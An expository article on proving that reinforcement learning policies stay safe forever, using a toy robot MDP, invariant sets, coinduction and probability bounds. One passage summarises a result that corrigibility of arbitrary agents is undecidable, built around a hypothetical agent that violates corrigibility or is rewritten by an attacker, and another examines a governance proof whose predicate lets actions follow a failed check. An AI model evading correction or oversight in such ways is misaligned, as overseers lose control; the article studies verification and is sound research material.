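# Inductive and coinductive proofs that a reinforcement learning policy stays safe forever

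## What it means for a policy to be safe forever

Infinite-horizon safety is the property that a system never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs. It matters most for controllers without a natural stopping time, such as a car's cruise control or a robot in a warehouse. It is hard to establish for a learned controller because no engineer wrote the rule it follows. A proof has to cover infinitely many steps, which tests and simulations cannot do. The usual method is to check a condition on a single step, then use induction, or its dual, coinduction, to extend the conclusion to every later step.

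"Safety" here means that nothing bad ever happens, a sense computer science has used since Leslie Lamport's 1977 work on concurrent programs. Its counterpart, liveness, means that something good eventually happens. A safe system can still be useless. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) give the example of a cruise control that always decelerates, which is trivially safe but fails to stay close to the car ahead, as it is meant to.

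### Models, policies and learning

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model with states, actions and, for each state and action, probabilities of the next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which is a set of states with probabilities of moving from each to the next. If the policy picks actions at random, the chain's probability of moving from s to s′ is the average of the MDP's probabilities over the actions, weighted by the probability that the policy picks each action in s.

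Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The learning program acts, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward in total. A policy's value function gives the expected total of future rewards from each state. Usually a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. Near rewards then count for more than distant ones, and the infinite sum stays finite when γ is below 1. In robotics the learned policy is typically a deep neural network. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) lists among the known weaknesses of such networks that they are hard to interpret and generalise poorly to situations unlike their training.

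### A robot near a slope

A very small MDP is enough to make the problem concrete. A robot has five states, and only one of them offers a choice.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Home | work | Edge (0.5) or Dock (0.5) |
| Edge | back | Home (0.9) or Slope (0.1) |
| Edge | park | Dock (1) |
| Slope | no choice | Crash (1) |
| Dock | no choice | Dock (1) |
| Crash | no choice | Crash (1) |

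The learned policy always picks "back" at Edge. Starting from Home, the robot goes to Dock with probability 0.5 and stays there forever. With probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, it goes to Edge and is back at Home after two steps, where the same probabilities apply again. With probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, it goes to Edge, then to Slope, and crashes on the third step.

An unsafe state is one that the system must never enter. Here the only unsafe state is Crash. A robot on Slope can no longer avoid Crash, but Slope itself does not count as unsafe, so a monitor that only checks whether the current state is unsafe would raise no alarm there.

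Defining safety by single states can also cover rules that depend on the past, such as "after pressing the button, stay out of the danger zone". The tutorial *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) describes the standard reduction, which adds a small finite-state monitor that tracks the history that the rule depends on. Each pair of system state and monitor state becomes a new state, and a pair is unsafe if the monitor has registered a violation. This works because any violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps.

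### Finite and infinite horizons

A run is n-step safe if it contains no unsafe state in its first n steps, and the n-step risk of a state is the probability that a run starting there is not n-step safe. Under the learned policy, the n-step risk of Home is 0 for n = 2, 0.05 for n = 3 and 0.0725 for n = 5. Within five steps, the robot can go round the loop once and crash on its second visit to Edge. Safety claims in current practice often limit risk over a fixed number of steps. For example, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and aerial robots, requires the robot to stay in the safe set for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

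Infinite-horizon safety drops the limit on n. The term "risk" on its own means the probability of ever entering an unsafe state from a given state. For the robot at Home, the risk is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Risk is a value function with a reward of 1 for the first entry into an unsafe state and no discounting.

A longer horizon can only add ways to fail, so the n-step risk never falls as n grows, and its limit is the infinite-horizon risk. Every n-step risk is therefore a lower bound on the infinite-horizon risk, and can refute a claim of infinite-horizon safety if it is high enough but cannot prove one.

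### Three strengths of claim

A policy is *surely* safe from a given state if no run from there enters an unsafe state. It is safe *with probability one*, or almost surely, if the runs that enter an unsafe state have total probability zero. It is safe *with probability at least p* if the probability of entering an unsafe state is at most 1 − p. A robot that always parks at Edge is surely safe from Home. The learned policy is not, because it enters an unsafe state from Home with probability 1/11. It is therefore safe with probability at least 0.9, but not with probability at least 0.95.

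A card game from Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, shows the difference between the first two. Someone has removed one card from a deck of 52. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as she likes, and wins by naming the missing card. If she waits to guess until she has seen 51 different cards, she wins with probability one. She does not win surely, because one of those cards might never turn up. Similarly, the robot could move back and forth between Home and Edge forever under the learned policy, though the probability of this is zero.

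Both examples are about something good eventually happening. For safety in a finite MDP, being surely safe and being safe with probability one are equivalent, as Chatterjee and colleagues explain. A run that violates safety does so after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability, so if any run leads to a crash, the risk is above zero. With continuous states or disturbances, the two can differ again. A drone that crashes only when a random gust takes one exact value from a continuous distribution is safe with probability one but not surely safe.

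The assumptions in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) exclude such cases. The paper assumes that the dynamics are continuous, the safe region is closed and bounded, and every neighbourhood of a possible disturbance has positive probability. Under these assumptions, if one sequence of disturbances leads out of the safe region, so do all sequences close enough to it, and together these have positive probability.

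In finite models, if some policies come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, another policy attains it. Safety therefore has no intermediate grade in which a designer can push the risk as close to zero as she likes without reaching zero. Chatterjee and colleagues recall this result for MDPs, and *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (2026) contains a proof for games in which a team of players faces opponents.

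Sure safety in a finite model therefore depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Changing the robot's chance of slipping at Edge from 0.1 to 0.001 changes the risk of the learned policy but not whether parking is surely safe. Adding a new transition, however improbable, can make a surely safe policy no longer surely safe.

### The leaky dock

Suppose that at each step in Dock, the robot stays there with probability 0.999999 and moves to Crash with probability 0.000001, perhaps because a brake can fail. The rest of the model is unchanged. The probability of surviving n steps from Dock is now 0.999999^n, which gives the following survival probabilities under the learned policy.

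| Steps | From Dock, intact | From Dock, leaky | From Home, intact | From Home, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | about 37% | 90.9% | about 33% |
| unlimited | 100% | 0 | 90.9% | 0 |

The two models are nearly indistinguishable over a thousand steps, but over unlimited time the robot in the leaky model crashes with probability one from every state. Parking does not help, since it leads to the same dock. The probability of staying safe forever is therefore below any fixed p above zero, so all three claims fail, even the weakest.

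Testing is unlikely to reveal this. If engineers start the robot at the leaky Dock and run 100 episodes of 1,000 steps each, they have about a 90% chance of seeing no crash. When n independent runs contain no failure, testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate per run is below about 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce n clean runs about 5% of the time. A hundred clean episodes therefore bound the risk per episode at roughly 3%, and a bound of one in a billion takes about three billion clean episodes. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026), which deals with ordinary software, stresses that finding no bugs does not by itself yield a failure rate with a stated confidence.

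More testing would catch this particular leak, but for any test budget, some smaller leak would probably go undetected, and any leak above zero raises the risk over unlimited time to one. The bound also applies only to episodes of the tested length. It cannot be extended to step 1,001 without further knowledge of the system, such as that it cannot enter new states after step 1,000.

Verification covers every run that the model allows, while testing covers only a sample. However, a verifier with a horizon of 1,000 steps would correctly compute the leaky Dock's survival probability as 99.9%, and that horizon is too short to show whether the policy is safe forever. Bacci and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing methods for reinforcement learning systems covered only finite time, and they presented the first method without that limit for neural networks that control dynamical systems. They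 also raised the question of whether an agent learns a strategy that generalises beyond the length of its training episodes. Their cruise-control agents trained in episodes of at most 1,000 steps of a tenth of a second, or 100 seconds of driving, so their safety on a longer drive depends on such generalisation. At the same step length, a million steps take about 28 hours.

Constrained reinforcement learning, the usual way of training for safety, can also fail to rule out late violations. The designer assigns a cost to bad events and asks for a policy whose expected discounted cost stays below a threshold. With a cost of 1 for entering Crash and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted cost from the leaky Dock is about 0.0001, although the crash is certain. Goodall and colleagues warn that a policy can satisfy such a constraint by pushing violations far into the future.

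### Guarantees hold for a model

Every guarantee of infinite-horizon safety is relative to a model of the environment. The intact and leaky docks differ by only one in a million in one transition probability, but a correct proof that the robot is safe at the intact dock does not show that it is safe at the leaky one.

Bacci and colleagues note that a successful verification certifies an agent as safe only with respect to a model, and their results show how much the model can matter. With exact sensor readings, they proved 20 of 22 cruise-control agents safe for unlimited time. With a disturbance of at most 0.05 added to the readings, they proved only 5 of the 22 safe. The method has a time limit and can end without an answer, so a missing proof does not mean that the agent would crash, but the proofs for exact readings do not cover disturbed ones.

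The safety guarantee a designer can give depends on what the designer knows. According to Goodall and colleagues, exact knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics can support hard or probabilistic guarantees, and a deliberately pessimistic model supports worst-case guarantees. A model learned from data supports only guarantees that hold with high confidence or that rest on calibration against experience. Wu and colleagues treat an intermediate case, in which the dynamics are known but the distribution of the disturbance is not. They guarantee, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the sampled data, that the system stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − ε. Here ε bounds the remaining risk that the system becomes unsafe, and δ bounds the chance that the sample was misleading.

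### Three open points

The robot example raises three questions about proofs of infinite-horizon safety. One is when results about finitely many steps, or about a finite model, extend to unlimited time. Wu and colleagues say the difficulty is uniformity, because a finite-horizon guarantee covers only finitely many constraints, while safety forever requires a guarantee that covers all times at once. The 1,000-step figure for the leaky Dock does not extend to unlimited time because the survival probability keeps shrinking as the horizon grows.

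Another is what a one-step check can prove, meaning a condition that involves only a state and its immediate successors. This check is enough to prove the intact Dock safe forever, without simulation, because its only successor is Dock itself. Home and Edge are harder because the learned policy leaves both and sometimes crashes, so a useful check there has to produce a number.

The last is the effect of approximation. When the policy is a neural network and the model is an estimate, an engineer may be able to confirm the one-step condition only up to some small error. At Dock, an error of one in a million per step raises the risk from zero to one.

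## Invariant sets and the one-step proof

The intact Dock is safe forever because its only successor is Dock. The same argument works for any set of states that no step leads out of. Once the system is inside such a set, called an invariant set for the policy, it never leaves. Invariant sets are the standard way to prove sure safety, which depends only on each state's possible successors, not on their probabilities.

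A policy is surely safe from a starting state if some set I of states meets three conditions:

1. I contains the starting state.
2. I contains no unsafe state.
3. Under the policy, every possible successor of a state in I is also in I.

The proof is by induction on time. At time 0 the system is in I. If it is in I at time t, the closure condition (number 3), which only has to be checked over one step, implies that it is in I at time t + 1. The system is therefore in I at every time, and since I contains no unsafe state, the system is never in one.

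The set {Home, Edge, Dock} meets all three conditions for the robot that always parks at Edge. Home leads to Edge or Dock, Edge leads to Dock, and Dock leads to itself. The same set fails for the learned policy, because "back" at Edge can lead to Slope. Adding Slope does not help, since Slope leads to Crash. Every invariant set for the learned policy that contains Home also contains Crash, as expected, since the policy crashes from Home with probability 1/11. The learned policy is surely safe from Dock, with {Dock} as the invariant set. In the leaky model even {Dock} fails, because Dock can lead to Crash.

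Invariant sets can also cover infinitely many states. Suppose a robot follows a painted line, and x is its sideways distance from the line in centimetres. At each step the policy halves x and the uneven floor adds a disturbance d between −1 and 1, so the next distance is x/2 + d. A distance of 3 or more on either side is unsafe. The interval from −2 to 2 is invariant, because |x| ≤ 2 implies |x/2 + d| ≤ 1 + 1 = 2.

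Computing the reachable states step by step would not finish here. From x = 0 the robot can be anywhere in [−1, 1] after one step, [−1.5, 1.5] after two and [−1.75, 1.75] after three, and the interval keeps growing without ever reaching 2. The proof is short because the invariant set is slightly larger than necessary. Step-by-step computation has a further problem with a neural network in the loop. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a representative method that pushes overestimates of the reachable states through the policy and the dynamics, and notes that these overestimates become more conservative as the horizon grows.

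### Why "the next state is not unsafe" is too weak

Checking only that the next state is not unsafe does not guarantee that the robot stays safe. At Edge, the action "back" passes this check because it leads to Home or Slope, neither of which is unsafe. But a robot on Slope is bound to crash.

The shortcut fails because it compares the successors with the set of all states that are not unsafe, {Home, Edge, Dock, Slope}, which is not closed because Slope leads to Crash. Looking two steps ahead would catch the problem in this example, but it would miss a slope that takes ten steps to slide down.

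The parking policy shows that a true claim can fail the closure condition. A robot that starts in Home and follows this policy never enters Crash, so the claim "the robot is not in Crash" holds at every step. But the set of states that satisfy the claim is not closed, because it includes Slope. To prove the claim, an engineer has to replace it with a stronger one, "the robot is in Home, Edge or Dock". Mathematicians do the same when they strengthen an induction hypothesis to make a proof work.

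Most tools for verifying learned policies check individual decisions rather than closure. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification. The tool takes a region of possible inputs to the policy's network and determines whether any of them produces an action the engineer has listed as unsafe. In their survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the tool has to show that no sensor noise within a given bound makes the network choose "forward". The tool does not consider how the environment responds to the action. Only three of the methods they classify cover more than a single decision, and the survey lists infinite-horizon behaviour among the open challenges.

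Step-wise tools can still supply part of an invariance proof. If a tool verifies that the network picks "park" for every sensor reading that Edge can produce, and "park" leads only to Dock in the model, then closure holds at Edge. But the engineer must already know to list "back" as an unsafe action at Edge, and it belongs on that list only because Slope lies outside the invariant set.

### The same proof as coinduction

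The three conditions can also be read in a second way, which extends from sets to probabilities. For a fixed policy and any set X of states, let F(X) be the set of states that are not unsafe and whose possible successors all lie in X. This one-step operator F turns a guess X about which states are safe into a new guess. It is order-preserving, so adding states to X never removes states from F(X). In this notation, conditions 2 and 3 together become I ⊆ F(I).

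The Knaster–Tarski theorem concerns order-preserving maps on a complete lattice. A complete lattice is an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Sets of states ordered by inclusion form one, with unions as least upper bounds and intersections as greatest lower bounds. Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski published the theorem for sets in 1928, and Tarski published the general form in 1955. By the theorem, every order-preserving map F on a complete lattice has a least and a greatest fixed point, and

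- the least fixed point is the greatest lower bound of all x with F(x) ≤ x,
- the greatest fixed point is the least upper bound of all x with x ≤ F(x).

Two proof rules follow immediately. The induction rule is that if F(x) ≤ x, then the least fixed point of F is at most x. The coinduction rule is that if x ≤ F(x), then the greatest fixed point of F is at least x. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) build a family of certificates for MDPs on these two rules in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*.

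To prove the theorem for the greatest fixed point, let u be the least upper bound of all x with x ≤ F(x). Each such x satisfies x ≤ u, and F preserves order, so x ≤ F(x) ≤ F(u). Hence F(u) is an upper bound of these x, and since u is the least upper bound, u ≤ F(u). Applying F to both sides gives F(u) ≤ F(F(u)), so F(u) is one of these x. Therefore F(u) ≤ u, and so u = F(u). Every fixed point x satisfies x ≤ F(x), so x ≤ u, which makes u the greatest fixed point. Reversing the order throughout proves the claim about the least fixed point.

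The greatest fixed point of the safety operator F is the set W of states from which the policy is surely safe. A surely safe state is not unsafe, and all its successors are surely safe, so W ⊆ F(W). By the coinduction rule, W is therefore contained in the greatest fixed point. Conversely, the greatest fixed point satisfies conditions 2 and 3, so every state in it is surely safe by the induction on time.

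An invariant set I is thus a witness for coinduction. Since I ⊆ F(I), I lies inside the greatest fixed point by the coinduction rule, so every state in I is safe forever. The proof that Dock is safe assumes that Dock's successor is safe, and Dock is its own successor. This circularity is harmless because a safety violation always happens at some definite step. A run from I could reach an unsafe state only by leaving I at some step, which the closure condition rules out.

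Taking complements turns the coinductive argument into an inductive one. Let R(Y) be the set of all unsafe states together with every state that has at least one possible successor in Y. A state lies outside F(X) exactly when it is unsafe or has some successor outside X, so the complement of F(X) is R applied to the complement of X. The least fixed point of R is the set of states from which some run reaches an unsafe state, and it is the complement of the greatest fixed point of F. The two rules match in the same way:

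| | Coinduction | Induction |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | F, "cannot fail at once, and every successor is in the set" | R, "unsafe, or some successor is in the set" |
| Condition checked | I ⊆ F(I) | R(complement of I) ⊆ complement of I |
| Conclusion | I lies inside the set of surely safe states | Every state that can reach an unsafe one lies outside I |
| Parking robot | I = {Home, Edge, Dock} | complement of I = {Slope, Crash} |

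The conditions and conclusions in the two columns are equivalent. Whether someone calls an invariance proof inductive or coinductive depends only on whether they describe the safe states or the unsafe ones.

### Computing the largest safe set

In a finite model, a program can find the greatest fixed point by starting with all states and applying the one-step operator until the set stops changing. This also works when the policy has not yet been chosen. Let G(X) be the set of states that are not unsafe and that have at least one action whose possible successors all lie in X. The greatest fixed point of G contains the states from which some policy is surely safe. The rounds for the robot are as follows, first with a free choice of actions and then under the learned policy.

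| Round | Robot may choose | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home, Edge, Dock, Slope | Home, Edge, Dock, Slope |
| 2 | Home, Edge, Dock | Home, Edge, Dock |
| 3 | no change | Home, Dock |
| 4 | | Dock |
| 5 | | no change |

Round 1 removes Crash and round 2 removes Slope. If the robot can choose any action, round 3 keeps Edge because "park" leads only to Dock. A safe policy is then to pick, in each remaining state, an action that stays inside the set. At Edge the only such action is "park". Shielding is based on a filter that enforces this choice while the robot is running. Under the learned policy, round 3 removes Edge because "back" may lead to Slope, and round 4 removes Home because it may lead to Edge.

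The set after round n + 1 contains exactly the states that are surely safe for n steps. Home is in the set after round 3 but not after round 4, which agrees with its two-step risk of 0 and three-step risk of 0.05. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues record the same information as a distance to the target, here Crash. Their operator takes a function r on states and returns a function that is 0 at Crash and, at every other state, one more than the smallest value of r among its successors. Under the learned policy, its fixed point is 0 at Crash, 1 at Slope, 2 at Edge, 3 at Home and infinity at Dock. By the coinduction rule, any function r that nowhere exceeds the operator's output is a lower bound on the true distance, so if r is infinite at a state, no run from there reaches Crash. An invariant set is the special case in which r is infinite inside the set and 0 outside it.

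Checking an invariant set is much easier than finding one. Chatterjee and colleagues worry that verification tools can have bugs, rounding errors, unsound algorithms and faulty third-party libraries. If a tool outputs an invariant set along with its verdict, a small separate program can check the three conditions, which removes most of that worry. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that their certificates are sound and to generate such a checker.

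### When finite horizons are enough

If a fixed policy is surely safe for n steps, for every n, then it is surely safe forever. Otherwise, some run would enter an unsafe state at some step n, and the policy would not be surely safe for n steps. This holds for any number of states and any form of dynamics.

Testing every horizon n separately would take infinitely many checks, but in a model with N states, testing the horizon N − 1 is enough, because a shortest run to an unsafe state never visits the same state twice. For the robot, four steps are enough to decide sure safety. At the leaky Dock, sure safety fails after one step, even though 1,000 steps were too few to determine the long-run probability of survival.

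When a designer may still choose the policy, having a safe policy for every finite horizon no longer implies having one that is safe forever. *Quantitative Model-Checking of Controlled Discrete-Time Markov Processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) gives a simple example with states 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., where state 1 is unsafe. The system starts at 0, and the controller makes one decision, picking a whole number for the system to jump to. From there the system counts down by one at each step. To survive n steps, the controller picks n + 1, which puts the system at 2 after n steps and at 1 on the next. The lowest achievable probability of failure is therefore 0 for every finite horizon, but it is 1 over unlimited time because the countdown reaches 1 whichever number the controller picks.

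Showing that for every n there is a policy that is safe for n steps is weaker than showing that a single policy is safe for every n. A designer who retrains a controller for 1,000 steps, then 10,000, then 100,000 may succeed each time with a different policy, and none of those policies is guaranteed to be safe forever.

Applying G round by round shows where the argument fails. G removes state 2 in round 2, state 3 in round 3, and so on, while state 0 survives every round because there is always a larger number to pick. Only state 0 is left after all the finite rounds, and one more application of G removes it because every state it can jump to has gone. The greatest fixed point is therefore empty, but the finite rounds alone do not reach it. Tkachev and colleagues prove in general that the finite-horizon values of the lowest achievable risk converge to the infinite-horizon value exactly when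 their limit is a fixed point of the one-step operator. For the highest risk that any policy could cause, the finite-horizon values always converge to the infinite-horizon value. Proving that every policy is safe at each horizon therefore proves safety for unlimited time, whereas proving that some policy is safe at each horizon does not.

If each state has only finitely many actions, then any state with a safe policy for every finite horizon also has a policy that is safe forever. Suppose that for every n, some policy is safe from state s for n steps. Because s has finitely many actions, at least one action a must be the first move of such a policy for infinitely many n. A policy that is safe for n steps is also safe for fewer steps, so a is the first move of a safe policy for every n. Every successor of s under a therefore also has a safe policy for every n. It follows that the set X of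 states with this property is contained in G(X), and by coinduction some policy keeps the system in X forever. The proof holds even if there are infinitely many states or infinitely many successors per action.

Compactness can replace finiteness when there are infinitely many actions. For each n, the actions at s that allow n further safe steps form a nonempty set, and these sets shrink as n grows. If the sets are also compact (closed and bounded, in the case of a robot's motor commands), then some action belongs to all of them, by a standard theorem. They are compact, for instance, if the available commands form a closed and bounded range, the unsafe region is open, and the next state depends continuously on the current state and the command (with any disturbance held fixed). Tkachev and colleagues cite a textbook by Bertsekas and Shreve for sufficient conditions on the one-step operator.

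In the countdown example, the picks that allow n safe steps are the numbers above n, and no number is above every n. Tkachev and colleagues encode each pick m as the control value 1/m. The set of values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on is bounded but not closed, because the values approach 0 and the set does not contain it. Adding the control 0, which would send the system to a new state "infinity" where the countdown never ends, makes the set compact and also supplies a policy that is safe forever.

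### Why the method fails for "eventually"

The coinductive argument works for claims that something never happens, but it can prove false claims that something eventually happens. For the claim that the robot surely reaches Dock, the one-step operator L maps a set X to Dock together with all states whose successors all lie in X. The only successor of Crash is Crash, so {Crash} ⊆ L({Crash}), and coinduction would prove that a crashed robot eventually docks. This reasoning is circular because it assumes that the successor of Crash, which is Crash itself, eventually leads to Dock.

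The same circular reasoning was harmless for a safety claim, because a counterexample to safety must appear at a definite step. A counterexample to "eventually" is an infinite run in which the good event never comes, and no single step of that run violates the one-step condition. The greatest fixed point of L therefore contains every state, including Crash. The states that surely reach Dock form the least fixed point, but the coinduction rule gives information only about the greatest.

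Proofs of "eventually" therefore need a measure of progress, usually a ranking function. This function assigns a whole number to each state, and the number falls by at least one at every step until the goal. For the parking robot, the ranks 2 at Home, 1 at Edge and 0 at Dock prove that it always docks within two steps. Crash cannot have a finite rank, because its rank would have to be smaller than itself. Similarly, the one-step check of Chatterjee and colleagues can certify upper bounds on the probability of reaching a target by itself, but lower bounds also need a ranking function because the check's operator can have spurious fixed points.

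### Finding an invariant

Every surely safe system has an invariant set, namely the set of states that it can reach from its start. This set contains the start, contains no unsafe state because the system is safe, and is closed because every successor of a reachable state is reachable. It is also the smallest invariant set that contains the start, and the greatest fixed point of F is the largest one without unsafe states. Any set that proves safety lies between the two. When the parking robot starts at Dock, the proof can use {Dock}, {Edge, Dock} or {Home, Edge, Dock}. In larger systems, an engineer can use this freedom to look for a set with a simple description, such as the interval in the line-following example.

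Knowing that an invariant exists does not provide a way to find it, however. The reachable states may be infinitely many and have no usable description. For arbitrary programs the obstacle is one of principle, because Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever halts. Suppose that every safe program had an invariant in some formal language in which a computer could check the three conditions. An algorithm could then decide whether any program is safe by running it to look for a violation while also checking every candidate invariant in turn, since one of the two searches would always succeed. If halting is treated as the unsafe state, the same algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So for any such language, some safe programs have no invariant that can be written in it.

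*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this kind of argument to corrigibility, the property that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi considers an agent whose code an attacker may have rewritten, so the verifier can assume nothing about it. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of agent and environment, whether the agent has a positive probability of ever violating corrigibility. For any program P, one can build an agent that simulates P, idles while P runs, and violates corrigibility if P halts. A verifier that worked for all agents would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The result still holds when the agent and the verifier can both consult the output of oversight protocols such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

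The theorem rules out a verifier that works for every agent, but particular agents or restricted classes of them may still be easy to verify. In a finite MDP, for example, the rounds of F always determine whether the agent stays safe, at least in principle, even if its policy is a network without memory. Nayebi mentions restricting the class of agents but thinks developers are unlikely to accept this, and instead limits the horizon. Whether an agent can violate corrigibility within H steps is decidable. If each step has finitely many outcomes, a program can check every run of length H, although the number of runs may grow exponentially with H.

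Nayebi also claims a fast randomised test for this finite-horizon case, but the proof supports a weaker result. By definition, an agent is safe only if its probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The test runs the agent many times, adds noise to protect privacy, and outputs "safe" if the estimated failure rate is below 1/4. It can distinguish a failure rate of zero from a large one but not from a small one. The learned robot policy has a risk of 1/11 from Home, so it would usually pass at any horizon.

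### A machine-checked proof for AI workflows

Restricting the class of programs can make safety provable for every program in the class, including those that run forever. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) does this for Mashin, a system for running AI workflows. McCann works at the company that sells Mashin. Mashin programs can act on the outside world only by issuing requests, such as a call to a language model or a web request, and an interpreter runs checks before carrying out each one.

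The safety property is a coinductive predicate on possibly infinite trees of program behaviour, with a permission flag that is initially off. A check turns the flag on, and an external action is allowed only while the flag is on. The predicate is the greatest fixed point of these one-step rules. Here, an unsafe state is one in which the program is about to act with the flag off. McCann proves in the proof assistant Rocq that every program satisfies the predicate when it runs through the interpreter, and that a program that acts without any check does not.

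The predicate guarantees that some check comes before every external action, but not that the check was correct or that it passed. Any check turns the flag on, whatever its result, and nothing turns it off, so a program could fail one check, then act any number of times, and still satisfy the predicate. The interpreter is stricter because it repeats its checks for every request and loops forever without acting if one fails. McCann proves separately, for a formal specification of the interpreter, that a refused request causes no external action.

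Like the robot proofs, these theorems hold for a model, and McCann lists faithful implementation of that model as an assumption. To test this assumption, McCann compared the specification with the running system on more than 70,000 random inputs. The 188th input exposed a bug that unit tests had missed in the running system's list of permissions. After the fix, the specification and the system agreed on every input.

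## Bounding the probability of ever failing

No invariant set can prove the learned policy safe from Home, because the robot crashes from there with probability 1/11. A designer who can tolerate some risk instead needs a proof of an upper bound on that risk, for example that the probability of ever crashing from Home is at most 10%. The induction rule can also prove such bounds if we replace sets of states with functions that assign each state a probability.

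### Risk as a least fixed point

For a fixed policy in a finite MDP, a guess x assigns each state s a number x(s) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. The one-step operator B turns x into a new guess, B(x). At an unsafe state, B(x) is 1. At any other state, it is the average of x over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities under the policy.

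| State | B(x) at that state |
|---|---|
| Home | 0.5 · x(Edge) + 0.5 · x(Dock) |
| Edge | 0.9 · x(Home) + 0.1 · x(Slope) |
| Slope | x(Crash) |
| Dock | x(Dock) |
| Crash | 1 |

The true risk satisfies x = B(x), because the risk of a state that is not unsafe is the average risk of its successors, but other functions satisfy it too. The equation for Dock is x(Dock) = x(Dock), so x(Dock) can be any number d. The remaining equations then give (1 + 10d)/11 at Home and (2 + 9d)/11 at Edge. The robot can never crash from Dock, so the true risk has d = 0, which gives 1/11 at Home and 2/11 at Edge. Setting d = 1 also solves the equations, but it gives every state the value 1.

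In every finite model, the true risk is the least of these solutions. If 0 stands for the function that is zero everywhere, then B(0) is the 0-step risk, and each further application of B adds one step to the horizon. Let x be any fixed point. Since 0 ≤ x and B preserves order, Bⁿ(0) ≤ Bⁿ(x) = x for every n. Every finite-horizon risk is therefore at most x, and so is their limit, which is the risk over unlimited time. That limit is itself a fixed point, so it is the least one. The Knaster–Tarski theorem also guarantees that a least fixed point exists.

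If the policy is not yet fixed, B takes either the largest average over the available actions (Bmax) or the smallest (Bmin). The least fixed point of Bmax is the highest risk that any policy can cause, and the least fixed point of Bmin is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve. In a finite MDP, the finite-horizon values converge to both. The countdown example, where they did not converge to the lowest risk, needed infinitely many actions.

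### Why value iteration stops too early

In a model with five states, a person can set Dock to 0 and solve the remaining linear equations. For large models the standard algorithm is value iteration, which starts from 0 and applies B again and again. On the robot it produces these n-step risks:

| Steps | Home | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0725 | 0.145 |
| 7 | 0.0826 | 0.1653 |
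| 11 | 0.0892 | 0.1785 |
| unlimited | 0.0909 | 0.1818 |

Every row for a finite number of steps understates the risk of ever failing. At Home the gap shrinks by a factor of 0.45 every two steps but never closes, so a program has to stop before it reaches the exact answer. The usual rule is to stop when no value changes by more than a small threshold in one round. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) report in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that most model checkers, the programs that do these calculations, use a threshold of 10⁻⁶ by default. They stress that the threshold has no formal relation to the distance between the reported value and the true one.

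The leaky dock shows how large that distance can be. The true risk there is 1. Value iteration raises Dock's value from 0 to 0.000001 in the first round and adds slightly less than 0.000001 in the second. The second change is below the threshold, so a program that starts at Dock stops and reports a risk of about two in a million. Some tools measure each change relative to the current value, in which case the program runs for about 693,000 rounds and reports a risk of 0.5. A smaller threshold helps with this leak, but the same error would occur with a smaller leak.

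Researchers first demonstrated the problem on models built to exhibit it. Hartmanns and Kaminski note that it has since appeared in standard benchmarks and real case studies.

### Checking a guess once

We can instead guess an upper bound u and apply B to it once. If B(u) ≤ u at every state, then by the induction rule the least fixed point of B is at most u, so u is an upper bound on the probability of ever failing. Here is a guess for the robot.

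| State | Guess u | B(u) |
|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1 |
| Edge | 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 |
| Dock | 0 | 0 |
| Crash | 1 | 1 |

No value rises, so the risk is at most 10% from Home and at most 20% from Edge. These five calculations prove upper bounds, which value iteration from zero cannot do in any number of rounds because it produces only lower bounds.

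An invariant set is the special case in which u takes only the values 0 and 1. The set consists of the states with u = 0, none of which is unsafe or has a successor outside the set. For models with continuous states, the counterpart of u is a supermartingale.

The guess fails at the leaky Dock, where u is 0 but B(u) is 0.000001. Any valid u must satisfy u(Dock) ≥ 0.999999 · u(Dock) + 0.000001, and the only probability that does is 1.

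The guess u in the table also bounds the risk for policies other than the learned one. The only other action is "park" at Edge, which leads to Dock and gives an average of 0, below u's value of 0.2 at Edge. So Bmax(u) ≤ u, and the risk of ever failing from Home is at most 10% under any policy, including one that chooses at random or remembers the past.

Every true upper bound can be proved this way, because the exact risk passes the check with equality. The remaining problem is to find a suitable u without knowing the exact risk.

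### Two ways to find the guess

Interval iteration runs a second value iteration from above, starting with the value 1 at every state. Since B preserves order, every function u in this descending sequence satisfies B(u) ≤ u and is an upper bound on the probability of failure. The algorithm stops when the lower and upper values are close enough.

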